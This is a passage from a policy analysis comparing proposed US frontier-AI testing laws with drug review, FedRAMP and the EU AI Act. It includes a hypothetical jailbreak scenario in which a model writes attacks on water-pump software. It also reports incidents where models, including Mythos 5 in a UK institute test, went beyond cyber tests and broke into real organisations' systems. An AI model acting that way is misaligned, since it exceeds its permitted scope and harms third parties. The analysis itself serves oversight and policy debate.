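| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish a safety framework and follow it; hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough |

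The yearly auditor checks whether a company keeps its own promises, while the licensed evaluator also judges whether those promises are adequate. They are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a more useful model could be allowed to carry more risk. Evaluators must prove their independence and submit their methods to a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, who can revoke their licences. They report at least every six months, and sooner if new information undermines an earlier finding.

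The Act would give supporters of pre-release testing less than its reputation suggests, because it lets a developer release a model without waiting for its licensed evaluator. The developer must follow its own written procedure for deciding whether a model is safe to release, and must publish its risk assessments no later than the release. But the evaluator works on a six-month cycle, so a model released in February might first appear in an evaluator's report in July.

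The evaluations would also start late. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the biggest developers would then have up to a year from the first licence to hire an evaluator. If Congress passed the Act in March 2027, these developers could lawfully go without a licensed evaluator until about September 2028.

The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers without that wait, and could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The definition uses the same figures as Anthropic's draft, 50 people or $1 billion, but covers more dangers, including chemical and nuclear weapons and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. Breaking an emergency order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

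This section would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That seems meant to prevent another letter like the one Lutnick sent Anthropic in June, but it might not. His letter cited the danger that foreign military intelligence services would get the models. An official who gave that reason again could argue that the new letter did not concern catastrophic risk as the Act defines it.

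Commerce can raise the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less computing, so in a few years a dangerous model might fall below the threshold, and only Congress could bring it under the law. Anthropic's June framework started at 10²⁵ operations and allowed for a later threshold based on what a model can do.

### The Great American AI Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill

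The FRONTIER Act grew out of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that the same six members released on 4 June. The draft also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research. It would have required outside audits every six months for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act keeps six-monthly reports only for much larger companies.

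The June draft would also have given CAISI a statutory basis and a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). It would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI.

The draft's three-year ban on state laws about AI development caused the most trouble. Trahan had faced significant pushback over the idea before the draft came out, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought the ban made it worse than no law. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. The sponsors advanced the frontier rules in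 the FRONTIER Act, while the larger text remained a discussion draft.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the oldest of the four bills, would give the government the most access. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. The Energy Department would test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and could demand their code, training data and weights. A company that refused to take part could not release its model and would owe at least $1 million a day if it released the model anyway. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

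The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would not require a model to pass the tests. A developer that cooperated fully could still release a model with terrible results, although the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee and has not passed it.

| Question | Hawley–Blumenthal | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft |
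|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Frontier models, with audits for developers earning over $500 million a year | Over 10²⁶ operations, with the strictest duties for the biggest developers | Frontier models |
| Tester | Energy Department | Private auditor | Licensed private evaluator | Registered private evaluator with no licence |
| Deadline | None for finishing a test | Audit every six months | Report at least every six months | 72 hours to report an imminent risk |
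| Standard for blocking | Refusal to take part | None known | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Who decides | Nobody: the ban is automatic | The developer | Commerce Secretary | Federal court |
| Penalties | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order | At least contempt of court for defying an order |
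| Appeal | No special route | No special route | Commerce hearing, then a federal court in Washington | Higher federal courts |
| State law | No override | Three-year override on AI development | Override on transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Similar override, plus a bar on states suspending models |

The FRONTIER Act's override covers fewer subjects than the earlier three-year ban, but it is permanent. It forbids states to adopt or enforce "new substantive obligations" on developers on those subjects. The word "new" might exempt laws already in force, though Hashim expects the California, New York and Illinois laws to be overridden. States would keep their laws on children, privacy, civil rights and their own purchases of AI, and their attorneys general could sue developers for breaking the federal rules.

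### A disputed jailbreak under two bills

In a hypothetical case, one of the biggest developers has released a model, and researchers at another company find a jailbreak that gets it to write a working attack on software that controls water pumps in 5 of 100 attempts. The developer replies that two older public models can do the same. Two evaluators disagree about whether that is true, and the Commerce Secretary is alarmed.

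Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order before anyone had finished a technical assessment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. The Secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why there was no time, and would have to send the order to Congress within three days. The order could take the whole model off the market or stop only certain uses, such as security work by customers whose identity the developer had not checked.

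If the developer asked for a hearing on day 2, Commerce would have to decide by day 32. It would have to show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supported it. But the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chose, would run the hearing. If Commerce won, the Secretary could issue a final order by day 39. That order could last up to 90 more days, and the Secretary could then renew it.

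The developer could go to court only after the final order, unless it claimed that the law was unconstitutional. The judge could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but not just because the judge read the evidence differently. The June withdrawal lasted 18 days, so under this bill it could have ended before any court reviewed it. But Anthropic would have received the evidence and a list of conditions for restoring its models.

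Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay on the market while Commerce prepared its petition. Commerce would have to persuade the judge that a disaster was imminent, even though the jailbreak usually fails and experts disagree about whether it enables anything that older models don't. Commerce would probably lose, and customers would never notice the dispute. But if the court took three weeks and the jailbreak was as dangerous as the Secretary feared, attackers would have had that time to use it.

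Which bill does better depends on how likely the alarm is to be true. Let *r* be the chance that the jailbreak would lead to a real attack during the dispute, *H* the harm from that attack, and *L* the cost of a needless shutdown. Shutting the model down first is better when *rH* is greater than (1 − *r*)*L*, which means

*r* > *L* / (*L* + *H*).

If the model earns $50 million a day, taking it off the market for 39 days costs $1.95 billion in revenue. For an attack that would do $1 billion in damage, the minimum in both bills, an immediate shutdown makes sense only if the alarm is at least 66% likely to be true. For a $20 billion attack, the threshold is 9%. If the Secretary restricted only the risky uses and this cost a tenth as much, the threshold for the $1 billion attack would fall to 16%. The power to issue a narrow order may therefore be the most valuable part of the FRONTIER Act's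 emergency section, if officials use it.

The claim about older models would be hard to resolve under the FRONTIER Act. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk counts help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", which favours the developer. But its exception for information available elsewhere applies only if the source is something "other than a foundation model", which favours the Secretary. Anthropic's main defence in June was that other companies' models could do the same things, so Congress would be wise to settle this point before the next dispute.

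### The arguments over a legal duty

The basic argument for mandatory testing is that a voluntary scheme puts more careful developers at a disadvantage, because they lose sales to competitors that don't wait for a test. A requirement for all developers would remove that disadvantage, at least among companies that American law can reach. Developers would also know the rules before they trained a model, instead of guessing how officials would react to it.

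Opponents worry about the burden of mandatory testing, most of which would be delay. The companies that need the assessments could afford them. If each one cost $20 million, an invented but generous figure, six of them over three years would come to 1.2% of the $10 billion that a developer must have spent to enter the FRONTIER Act's top tier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would limit delay by setting a deadline. CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release, but the developer could launch if CAISI had not finished by the deadline.

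The deadline protects companies from a slow tester, but it also means that an underfunded one could not stop a launch. The institute warns that such a rule would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. Congress would have to fund enough staff as well as set the deadline. The FRONTIER Act avoids delay more simply, by letting companies launch without waiting for the licensed evaluator, but this gives up part of the benefit of testing.

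Some critics object to regulation more generally. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticised a broad AI proposal by Senator Marsha Blackburn as a sharp departure from America's light-touch approach to technology. Amodei partly shares the concern and concedes that regulators often lack the information they need. The usual reply is that the law should be narrow. Blackburn's proposal included rules on children's online safety and digital copies of people, while the FRONTIER Act deals only with catastrophic risks from the most heavily trained models.

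Few start-ups can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, and under the FRONTIER Act one that did would mainly have to publish a report on each model and disclose serious incidents. The Act poses a greater risk to small firms that adapt somebody else's model. It counts the computing used in the original training run as well as in later changes, so a firm that spent a few thousand dollars adjusting a huge downloaded model might count as a frontier developer. A clearer definition would fix this.

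The size limits also keep companies that spend heavily but earn little out of the upper tiers, which require both high revenue and high spending. A laboratory that spent $8 billion on a powerful model and sold nothing would need no safety framework or auditor. Anthropic's June framework would have covered it, because either high revenue or high spending is enough under that framework.

Open-weight models are harder to control, since no order can recall copies people have already downloaded. Unlike the August framework, the FRONTIER Act does not exempt them. Publishing the weights of an existing model can count as a substantial modification that requires a new public report. An emergency order also covers altered versions of the named model and later models trained largely on its answers, unless the order provides otherwise. It binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts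 with them.

Defenders of open models can object that this would make American companies reluctant to publish weights while Chinese developers kept publishing theirs. A business that built on an open model could also have its own version restricted because of a flaw in the original. These drawbacks are real, and the Act can do little about a foreign company with no American assets. But testing models before release could reduce these drawbacks. If a model can do no more than those already available, the test should show that, and the developer can publish the weights.

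The objection Anthropic hears most is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Axios predicted in June that critics would accuse the company of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Ojha replies in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that Amodei made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead, so he did not adopt them to protect a lead. That answers the charge of opportunism, but a sincere proposal can still favour the company that wrote it. The October draft is better evidence of self-interest than the June essay, but it suggests an interest in weak rules rather than strict ones.

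Evaluators are open to capture too, because under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft the developer hires its own evaluator, and a strict one could lose business. The FRONTIER Act counters this with licences, rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly check on the industry's independence by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. *Congress moves at tech pace* takes the yearly check as a sign that lawmakers remember what happened in finance. But neither bill adopts the random assignment of evaluators that Anthropic suggested in June, which would do more than any of these measures to stop companies from choosing a lenient one.

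### Congress after the November elections

In September, Semafor reported that three senators, Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, were preparing a bill, and called it the only one with a chance of becoming law before 2027. Cruz said it would address catastrophic biological or nuclear risks. Punchbowl later reported that the three had been close to proposing the bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026).

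Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027. Bills that have not become law by then will lapse, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill will have to introduce them again. Reintroducing them will be easy because the texts are already written and both bills have bipartisan support. The change of control matters more because Democrats will run the committees that decide which bills get a hearing.

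It probably also makes a broad override of state law less likely. Companies want a single set of national rules, and the override is the main thing Congress can offer them in return for mandatory testing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the state bills that became law were modest and mostly copied what companies already did, while stronger ones stalled. But Hashim expected stronger state laws soon. Those would make the override more valuable to companies, and Democrats could ask for a stricter federal system in exchange.

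Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, and then Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Trump's June order rejected mandatory licensing, so it would be hard to win his support for a compulsory test before release. The FRONTIER Act might be more acceptable to him, because it lets companies launch models without permission and gives the emergency power to the Commerce Secretary. But it would also make officials set out their evidence in writing, show it to the developer and eventually defend it in court. In June a letter without any technical evidence was enough to take two models off the market, and no court ever ruled on it. By signing the act, Trump would give up some of his administration's freedom to act this way.

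## Approval processes that already have written rules: drug review, FedRAMP and the EU AI Act

Mike Posner, who directs a centre on business and human rights at New York University, proposed approving AI models like drugs before Kevin Hassett did, according to Just Security. Others want to borrow from FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services, or point to the European Union's AI Act. All three systems have written rules, so it is possible to work out what officials would have owed Anthropic under each on 12 June.

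### Getting a drug approved

Section 355 of title 21 of the US Code, reproduced in govinfo's *New drugs*, bars anyone from selling a new drug across state lines without an approved application.

A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the FDA the results and a plan for human trials. Unless the FDA objects within 30 days, the trials can begin. They usually run in three phases, starting with a few dozen volunteers and ending with hundreds or thousands of patients. In the last phase, researchers typically assign patients at random to the drug or to a placebo or existing treatment, so that the difference between the groups shows what the drug does.

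The company then applies for approval. The application must contain full reports of the studies, a list of the drug's ingredients, a description of how the company makes it, and the proposed label, according to the copy of the statute in CustomsMobile's *New drugs*.

The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether a drug application is complete enough to review. It aims to act on 90% of standard applications within 10 months and 90% of priority applications within 6. Priority review is for drugs that would significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition. If the drug has a new active ingredient, the review period starts at the end of the 60 days, so the target is about 12 months from submission, or 8 with priority. For most other drugs, the review period starts when the FDA receives the application.

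These are goals, and if the FDA misses one, the company still cannot sell the drug until it is approved. The FDA agreed to the goals in return for fees that help pay for its reviewers. The fee for an application with clinical data is now more than $4 million. Supporters of a deadline for AI testing have to find the staff to meet it, and fees are one way to pay for them.

If the FDA decides against approval, it sends a "complete response letter" that lists the problems it found and, where possible, suggests how to fix them. The FDA began publishing these letters in 2025. The company can resubmit the application, withdraw it or ask for a hearing, and can challenge a final refusal in a federal appeals court.

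### Taking a drug off the market

Before withdrawing a drug's approval, the FDA must normally tell the company why and offer it a hearing. The company has 30 days to request one, but the FDA can refuse if there is no real dispute about the facts. Under the FDA's rule, *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application* (eCFR), the agency can withdraw approval if it finds, for example, that experience or new tests show the drug to be unsafe, that there is no longer substantial evidence that it works, or that the application contained an untrue statement about something important.

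The drug usually stays on sale in the meantime, which can last years. In July 1968 the FDA told the makers of Alevaire, which it had approved in 1952, that the drug was ineffective and that it intended to withdraw approval. It did not formally offer them a hearing until December 1969, according to the ruling in *Sterling Drug Inc v. Weinberger*, available on OpenJurist. The dispute was still before a federal appeals court in 1974.

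The statute has a faster rule for emergencies. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend an approval immediately after finding an "imminent hazard to the public health", but must give the company prompt notice and the opportunity for an expedited hearing. The Secretary cannot delegate this power, according to the text in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938), so FDA officials who want an immediate suspension must persuade the Secretary to order it.

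The best-known use of this power was in 1977, when Health Secretary Joseph Califano suspended phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. He gave doctors 90 days to move their patients to other treatments. He had to consider the effects on patients of suddenly losing the drug as well as of continuing to take it.

The FDA can also ask a company to give up its right to a hearing and remove the drug voluntarily. If the company agrees, the FDA publishes a notice that briefly summarises the agency's and the company's views of the reasons for the withdrawal.

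### FedRAMP and its independent assessors

FedRAMP covers only cloud services for federal agencies, and has no say in whether a company can sell the same service to the public.

On FedRAMP's traditional route, a cloud company finds an agency to sponsor it. An independent assessor, normally a private firm that the company pays, tests the service's defences and recommends whether to accept the service. An official at the agency decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Other agencies can reuse the evidence, but each must make its own decision. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says that far too many people took a FedRAMP "authorization" to mean that the whole government had accepted the risk. The programme now calls it a certification.

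In early 2025, officials began an overhaul of FedRAMP called 20x. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) explains that 20x became widely available on 25 June 2026, along with a single set of rules developed through pilots and public comment. Under 20x, FedRAMP itself makes the official assessment, so a company does not need a sponsoring agency. Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* describes four certification classes, A to D, with progressively stricter requirements. FedRAMP will stop accepting new applications on the traditional route after 11 June 2027.

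20x also changes the assessor's job. Assessors must check that a company's security practices work in practice, and cover every rule each time, but they no longer recommend whether to certify the service. They explain their findings to FedRAMP, which decides. They can give general advice but cannot tell a company exactly what to do to pass. They also cannot enforce requirements that are not written on the programme's website, which the assessor version of FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* calls "ghost rules".

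A company that stops meeting FedRAMP's continuing requirements after it is certified will lose its certification. FedRAMP also plans to update the rules every year to cover new threats and technologies.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour for frontier models. The NSA director both sets the classified threshold and applies it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The proposal would add an independent assessor that takes no money from developers and leave the final decision to agencies whose staff have security clearances.

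### What the European Commission can do

The EU AI Act does not require approval before release. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, that they are building one. They must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale threats such as those to public health and security. The Act presumes that these rules cover any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

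The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties in stages. It can demand documents under Article 91. If those are insufficient, or if its scientific panel raises an alert about a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 (Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026). It can conduct the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. Testers can get the model's weights and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the testers did. When it chooses an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with developers in at least the previous 12 months. CAISI may get some of the same access, but only if the developer agrees.

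Under Article 93, the Commission can "request" that a developer comply with the Act, reduce a risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The standard for these requests is loose. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, a risk-reduction measure requires "serious and substantiated concern" after an evaluation, while a withdrawal only has to be "necessary and appropriate".

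The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect a few days earlier, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems but did not change this date. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal compliance talks the "first tool of choice" and reserves the new powers for cases where talks are not enough. The detailed rules on evaluations took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

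So far, the Commission is known to have used only the first of these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 developers received one, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases", but by early December it had not announced an evaluation under Article 92 or a measure under Article 93. The EU's cybersecurity agency, however, had been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since at least September.

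The hardest case so far is the summer's intrusions, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that the companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could take a released model off the European market but could do little about a dangerous experiment in a laboratory.

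The AI Office is also understaffed. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites a report by the research group Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### The same jailbreak under each set of rules

The table compares what Anthropic got on 12 June with what it would have been entitled to if similar rules had applied to AI models. The European rows are hypothetical for the additional reason that the Commission could not yet use its powers.

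| Procedure | Notice | Evidence | Hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | A phone call, then a letter a few hours later | No technical evidence in the letter | None |
| Drug law, ordinary | Written reasons before withdrawal | Proof that the product is unsafe or does not work | Before withdrawal |
| Drug law, emergency | Promptly after suspension | A Cabinet secretary's finding of imminent hazard | Expedited, after suspension |
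| FedRAMP | The written rule that the company had broken | An independent assessor's checks | Nothing comparable, as only federal customers are at stake |
| EU, ordinary | At least 10 working days before an order | Enough to make the order "necessary and appropriate" | Usually written comments before the order |
| EU, urgent | With the order | An apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage | As soon as possible after the order |

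The emergency rule for drugs is the closest match. Its requirement that only a Cabinet member can act would have changed nothing, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter himself. But Lutnick would also have had to find an imminent hazard and defend that finding at a hearing, where Anthropic could have shown that much weaker models produced the same exploit code. Anthropic would have received a clear statement of the case against it and a chance to answer it. However, the statute sets no date for the expedited hearing, so Fable 5 might still have been unavailable for 18 days.

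Califano also gave phenformin patients 90 days, while Anthropic reportedly got 90 minutes. A jailbreak can spread in hours, so 90 days would have been far too long if the danger was real. But officials could still have considered the people who would lose the model. For example, Lutnick could have let the organisations that were using Mythos 5 to repair their systems keep it, instead of returning it to some of them two weeks later.

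The call at 1 p.m. was similar to the FDA's requests for voluntary removal, but Anthropic lacked two protections that drug companies have. A drug company that refuses such a request can normally keep selling its product until after a hearing, and one that agrees has its account included in a public notice.

Under FedRAMP's rules, officials would have decided only whether federal agencies could keep using the models. The ban on ghost rules would have mattered more in the talks that followed, when officials reportedly insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. An assessor could not have enforced that demand unless it was already in the written rules, and a public comment period would probably have shown that it was impossible to meet.

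The EU AI Act gives developers the procedural rights in Article 18 of a 2019 regulation on product safety, according to the recital in Springlex (2024). Under that article, a company normally has at least 10 working days to respond before an authority issues an order. Counting from Friday 12 June, that period would have ended on 26 June, the day Lutnick let Mythos 5 return, and Anthropic might well have fixed the problem by then.

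The Commission can act faster if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, and can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. But it must first find an apparent breach of the Act. One narrow jailbreak would hardly be a breach in itself, so the Commission would have had to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. That would have been difficult because neither the Act nor its guidance specifies how far a developer must reduce a risk, as Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out. A European order would also have left Americans free to use the model. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer access to the documents behind its findings and at least 21 days to reply.

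### How far the comparisons hold

The FDA comparison never fit the administration's plans well. Tech Policy Press notes that the draft order Trump abandoned in May had only one mandatory provision, which directed the Attorney General to enforce the federal hacking law against people who use AI to break into computers. The order would have placed no new duties on the companies that build the models.

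The Cato Institute argued in July that the administration might have created an FDA for AI in practice. Its main complaint was that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. That is a fair description of what happened in June, but drug approval doesn't work that way. A drug company knows what its application must contain, and the FDA gives it a list of reasons if it turns the application down. The government had as much power to block Anthropic's product as the FDA has to block a drug, but it had few of the FDA's procedures.

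The length of drug review makes it hard to copy for AI models. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 only about eight months behind American models, so a developer that waited 12 months for a review might launch a model no better than one people could already download for free. A review of AI models would need to be much shorter, and it could be, because the tests take days or weeks rather than years.

There is little evidence so far that the EU AI Act has slowed releases. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% came late or not at all to the EU, compared with 7% for the UK. The analysis attributes most of the delays to regulation, mainly on data protection, and finds no strong evidence that the Act caused any. This is only mildly reassuring, because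 the data end before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on these models.

### Products that change

Bailey objected to the FDA comparison because AI systems can change after testing. If every change required a new approval, a developer would have to leave a known weakness unfixed while it waited.

Defenders of formal review can reply that regulators already handle products that change after approval. A drug company can strengthen a warning on a label immediately, as long as it tells the FDA at the same time, but it needs approval before making a major change to how it manufactures the drug. Since 2022, makers of medical devices, including devices that contain AI, have been able to get a plan for future changes approved in advance. FedRAMP was built for software that changes constantly. A rule for AI could let developers tighten safeguards immediately but require a new test before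 they loosen safeguards or release a more capable version.

This addresses the objection to a single, permanent approval. But a model can also become more dangerous when somebody else builds better tools around it, so the government would need to repeat some tests after release.

### Harm that depends on the user

Most of a drug's side effects fall on the patient who takes it, usually under a doctor's care. The worst harm from an AI model would fall on people who had never used it, and someone would normally have to intend that harm. A model may therefore be dangerous if a few people misuse it, even if it is harmless when millions of other customers use it.

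Drug regulators also consider misuse. In 2017 the FDA asked the maker of Opana ER, an opioid painkiller, to take it off the market because people were injecting it, which had contributed to outbreaks of HIV and hepatitis C. The company agreed. The FDA also allows the sale of thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, but only through certified doctors and pharmacies. This resembles the staged release of an AI model, except that the conditions are public, so a doctor can find out how to qualify.

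The comparison with Opana ER is limited because the FDA had years of data on how people were misusing the drug, whereas testers of an unreleased model have to guess what attackers will try. For misuse, drug regulation is therefore a better guide to restricting or withdrawing a model than to approving one.

### Tests without a trial

A drug trial can predict what will happen after approval because the patients in it resemble later patients. If a side effect strikes one patient in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 95% chance of including at least one case:

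1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The same calculation also gives a rough idea of the total harm. If a million people take the drug, about 1,000 will have the side effect.

Neither step works for a jailbreak, because the people who test a model are not a random sample of its future attackers, and attackers can share what they find. Randomly assigning volunteers to attempt a task with or without a model is a good way to measure how much the model helps, but researchers cannot use such a study to estimate how many people will want to cause harm.

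This is the most serious weakness of the drug analogy, and it makes "proven safe" an unrealistic standard. *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* offers a better comparison to the stress tests that regulators run on banks. In a stress test, the regulator describes a financial crisis and checks whether the bank would survive it, without estimating how likely the crisis is. An AI tester could similarly check whether a skilled team can break a model's safeguards in a fixed amount of time, and whether the model can complete a specified attack.

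Under that proposal, regulators could pause a release if the model crossed a threshold set in advance, but would have no say in how the developer trained it. Just Security has separately described the June order's cyber benchmark as scaffolding for a mandatory review of this kind.

### Approval and free speech

Some objections would apply even to a quick and accurate test. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that models produce speech, so requiring approval for them would look like a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before anyone has heard it. American courts rarely allow prior restraints. The argument would be strong against a review of what models say about politics but seems weaker against a test of whether a model can break into a water company's computers. No court has ruled on the question.

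The essay accepts voluntary testing, early access for people who defend computer systems, and a "rapid response to concrete threats". Officials would have described the 12 June action as such a response. So even people who reject drug-style approval have a reason to want rules like those for an imminent hazard, under which a named official must give reasons and the company gets a prompt hearing.

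## Who could run the tests: CAISI, NSA, research centres or private evaluators

No American organisation is well equipped to run all the tests these procedures would need. The table compares the main candidates. Federally funded research centres are outside organisations that do long-term technical work for one part of the government. METR, the only private evaluator in the table, is a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could do serious harm by acting on their own.

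| Candidate | Best at | Money, staff and computing | Security clearances | Independence | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Testing models in general | About $15 million in 2026 | Relies partly on other agencies | No fees from developers, but close to the White House | Few reports since June |
| NSA | Hacking | Large, but classified | Yes | Wants to use the models it judges | Almost none |
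| Federally funded research centres | Defence and software security | Existing Defense Department contracts | Yes | No fees from developers, but dependent on the department | Up to the department |
| Energy Department laboratories | Nuclear and biological weapons | Large staffs and supercomputers, mostly busy with other work | Yes | Use AI companies' models themselves | Limited by secrecy laws |
| METR | Misbehaving AI agents | Small staff that works partly on developers' systems | Not needed for work inside companies | Unpaid by Anthropic, but needs its permission | Publishes, with redactions |

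### CAISI's small budget

Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Federal Budget IQ. CAISI also had a $10 million government loan spread over two years. The think tank IFP puts CAISI's total funding for 2026 at about $15 million. It estimates that even a limited version of the centre, able to run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, would need $26 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks CAISI probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

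ABC News reported that Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's regular budget of $10 million, or roughly $80 million a year. If a technical employee costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, CAISI's $15 million would cover at most 60 people, and the British budget about 320. Both would have to employ fewer, because they also have to pay for computing.

OpenAI spent 700,000 GPU-hours searching GPT-5.6 for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million, so repeating the search for 15 models would use up CAISI's whole budget. The computing power that Anthropic promised for government research would help, but CAISI would then depend on a company it has to judge.

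CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the government fired a new director within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, but he may have little money to spare for CAISI. The administration asked Congress to cut funding for NIST's laboratories from $844 million in 2026 to $729 million in 2027, according to NIST, and the House proposed slightly less.

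Still, CAISI has influential supporters. Michael Kratsios told Obernolte in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the House Science Committee advanced Obernolte's bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise funding on 25 June. Authorisation only permits the spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the extra money each year.

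Even a tester with a larger budget can run an unsafe test. The British institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking puzzle on a simulated network, with the model's cyber safeguards off and a live internet connection, as was then the institute's standard practice. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its own report on 4 August and has changed the practice. If a secretive agency had the same accident, other testers might not learn from it.

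### The NSA's two jobs

The NSA employs people whose job is to break into foreign networks, so they can judge whether a model's attack would work against a well-defended target, which a public benchmark can only approximate. They also know which weaknesses hostile states are looking for. But this experience helps little with judging biological risks or deciding how many harmless requests a filter should block.

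The NSA's spying also creates a conflict of interest. If a model finds a software flaw during a test, the agency can report it or keep it secret and exploit it. The government has an interagency process for such decisions, but most of its work is secret and the NSA runs its secretariat. In 2017 hackers published a tool, widely attributed to the NSA, that attacked a Windows flaw the agency had reportedly known about for years. Weeks later the WannaCry attack used the same flaw and disrupted hospitals across England.

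This conflict is more likely to affect what the NSA does with the flaws the model finds, and how soon it wants other defenders to have the model, than to distort its measurements. An agency that wants to use a model has no obvious reason to understate what the model can do. The NSA may also hesitate to challenge a company whose next model it wants.

Secrecy also makes honest mistakes harder to find. CAISI could check its setup for GLM-5.2 against the developer's published scores. But if the NSA's private tests revealed only part of a model's ability, few people outside the agency would be able to tell.

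### The Federation of American Scientists' proposal

The Federation of American Scientists objects to letting the NSA director both set the threshold for a covered frontier model and apply it. A threshold that is too low will subject harmless models to unnecessary review, while one that is too high will exempt dangerous models.

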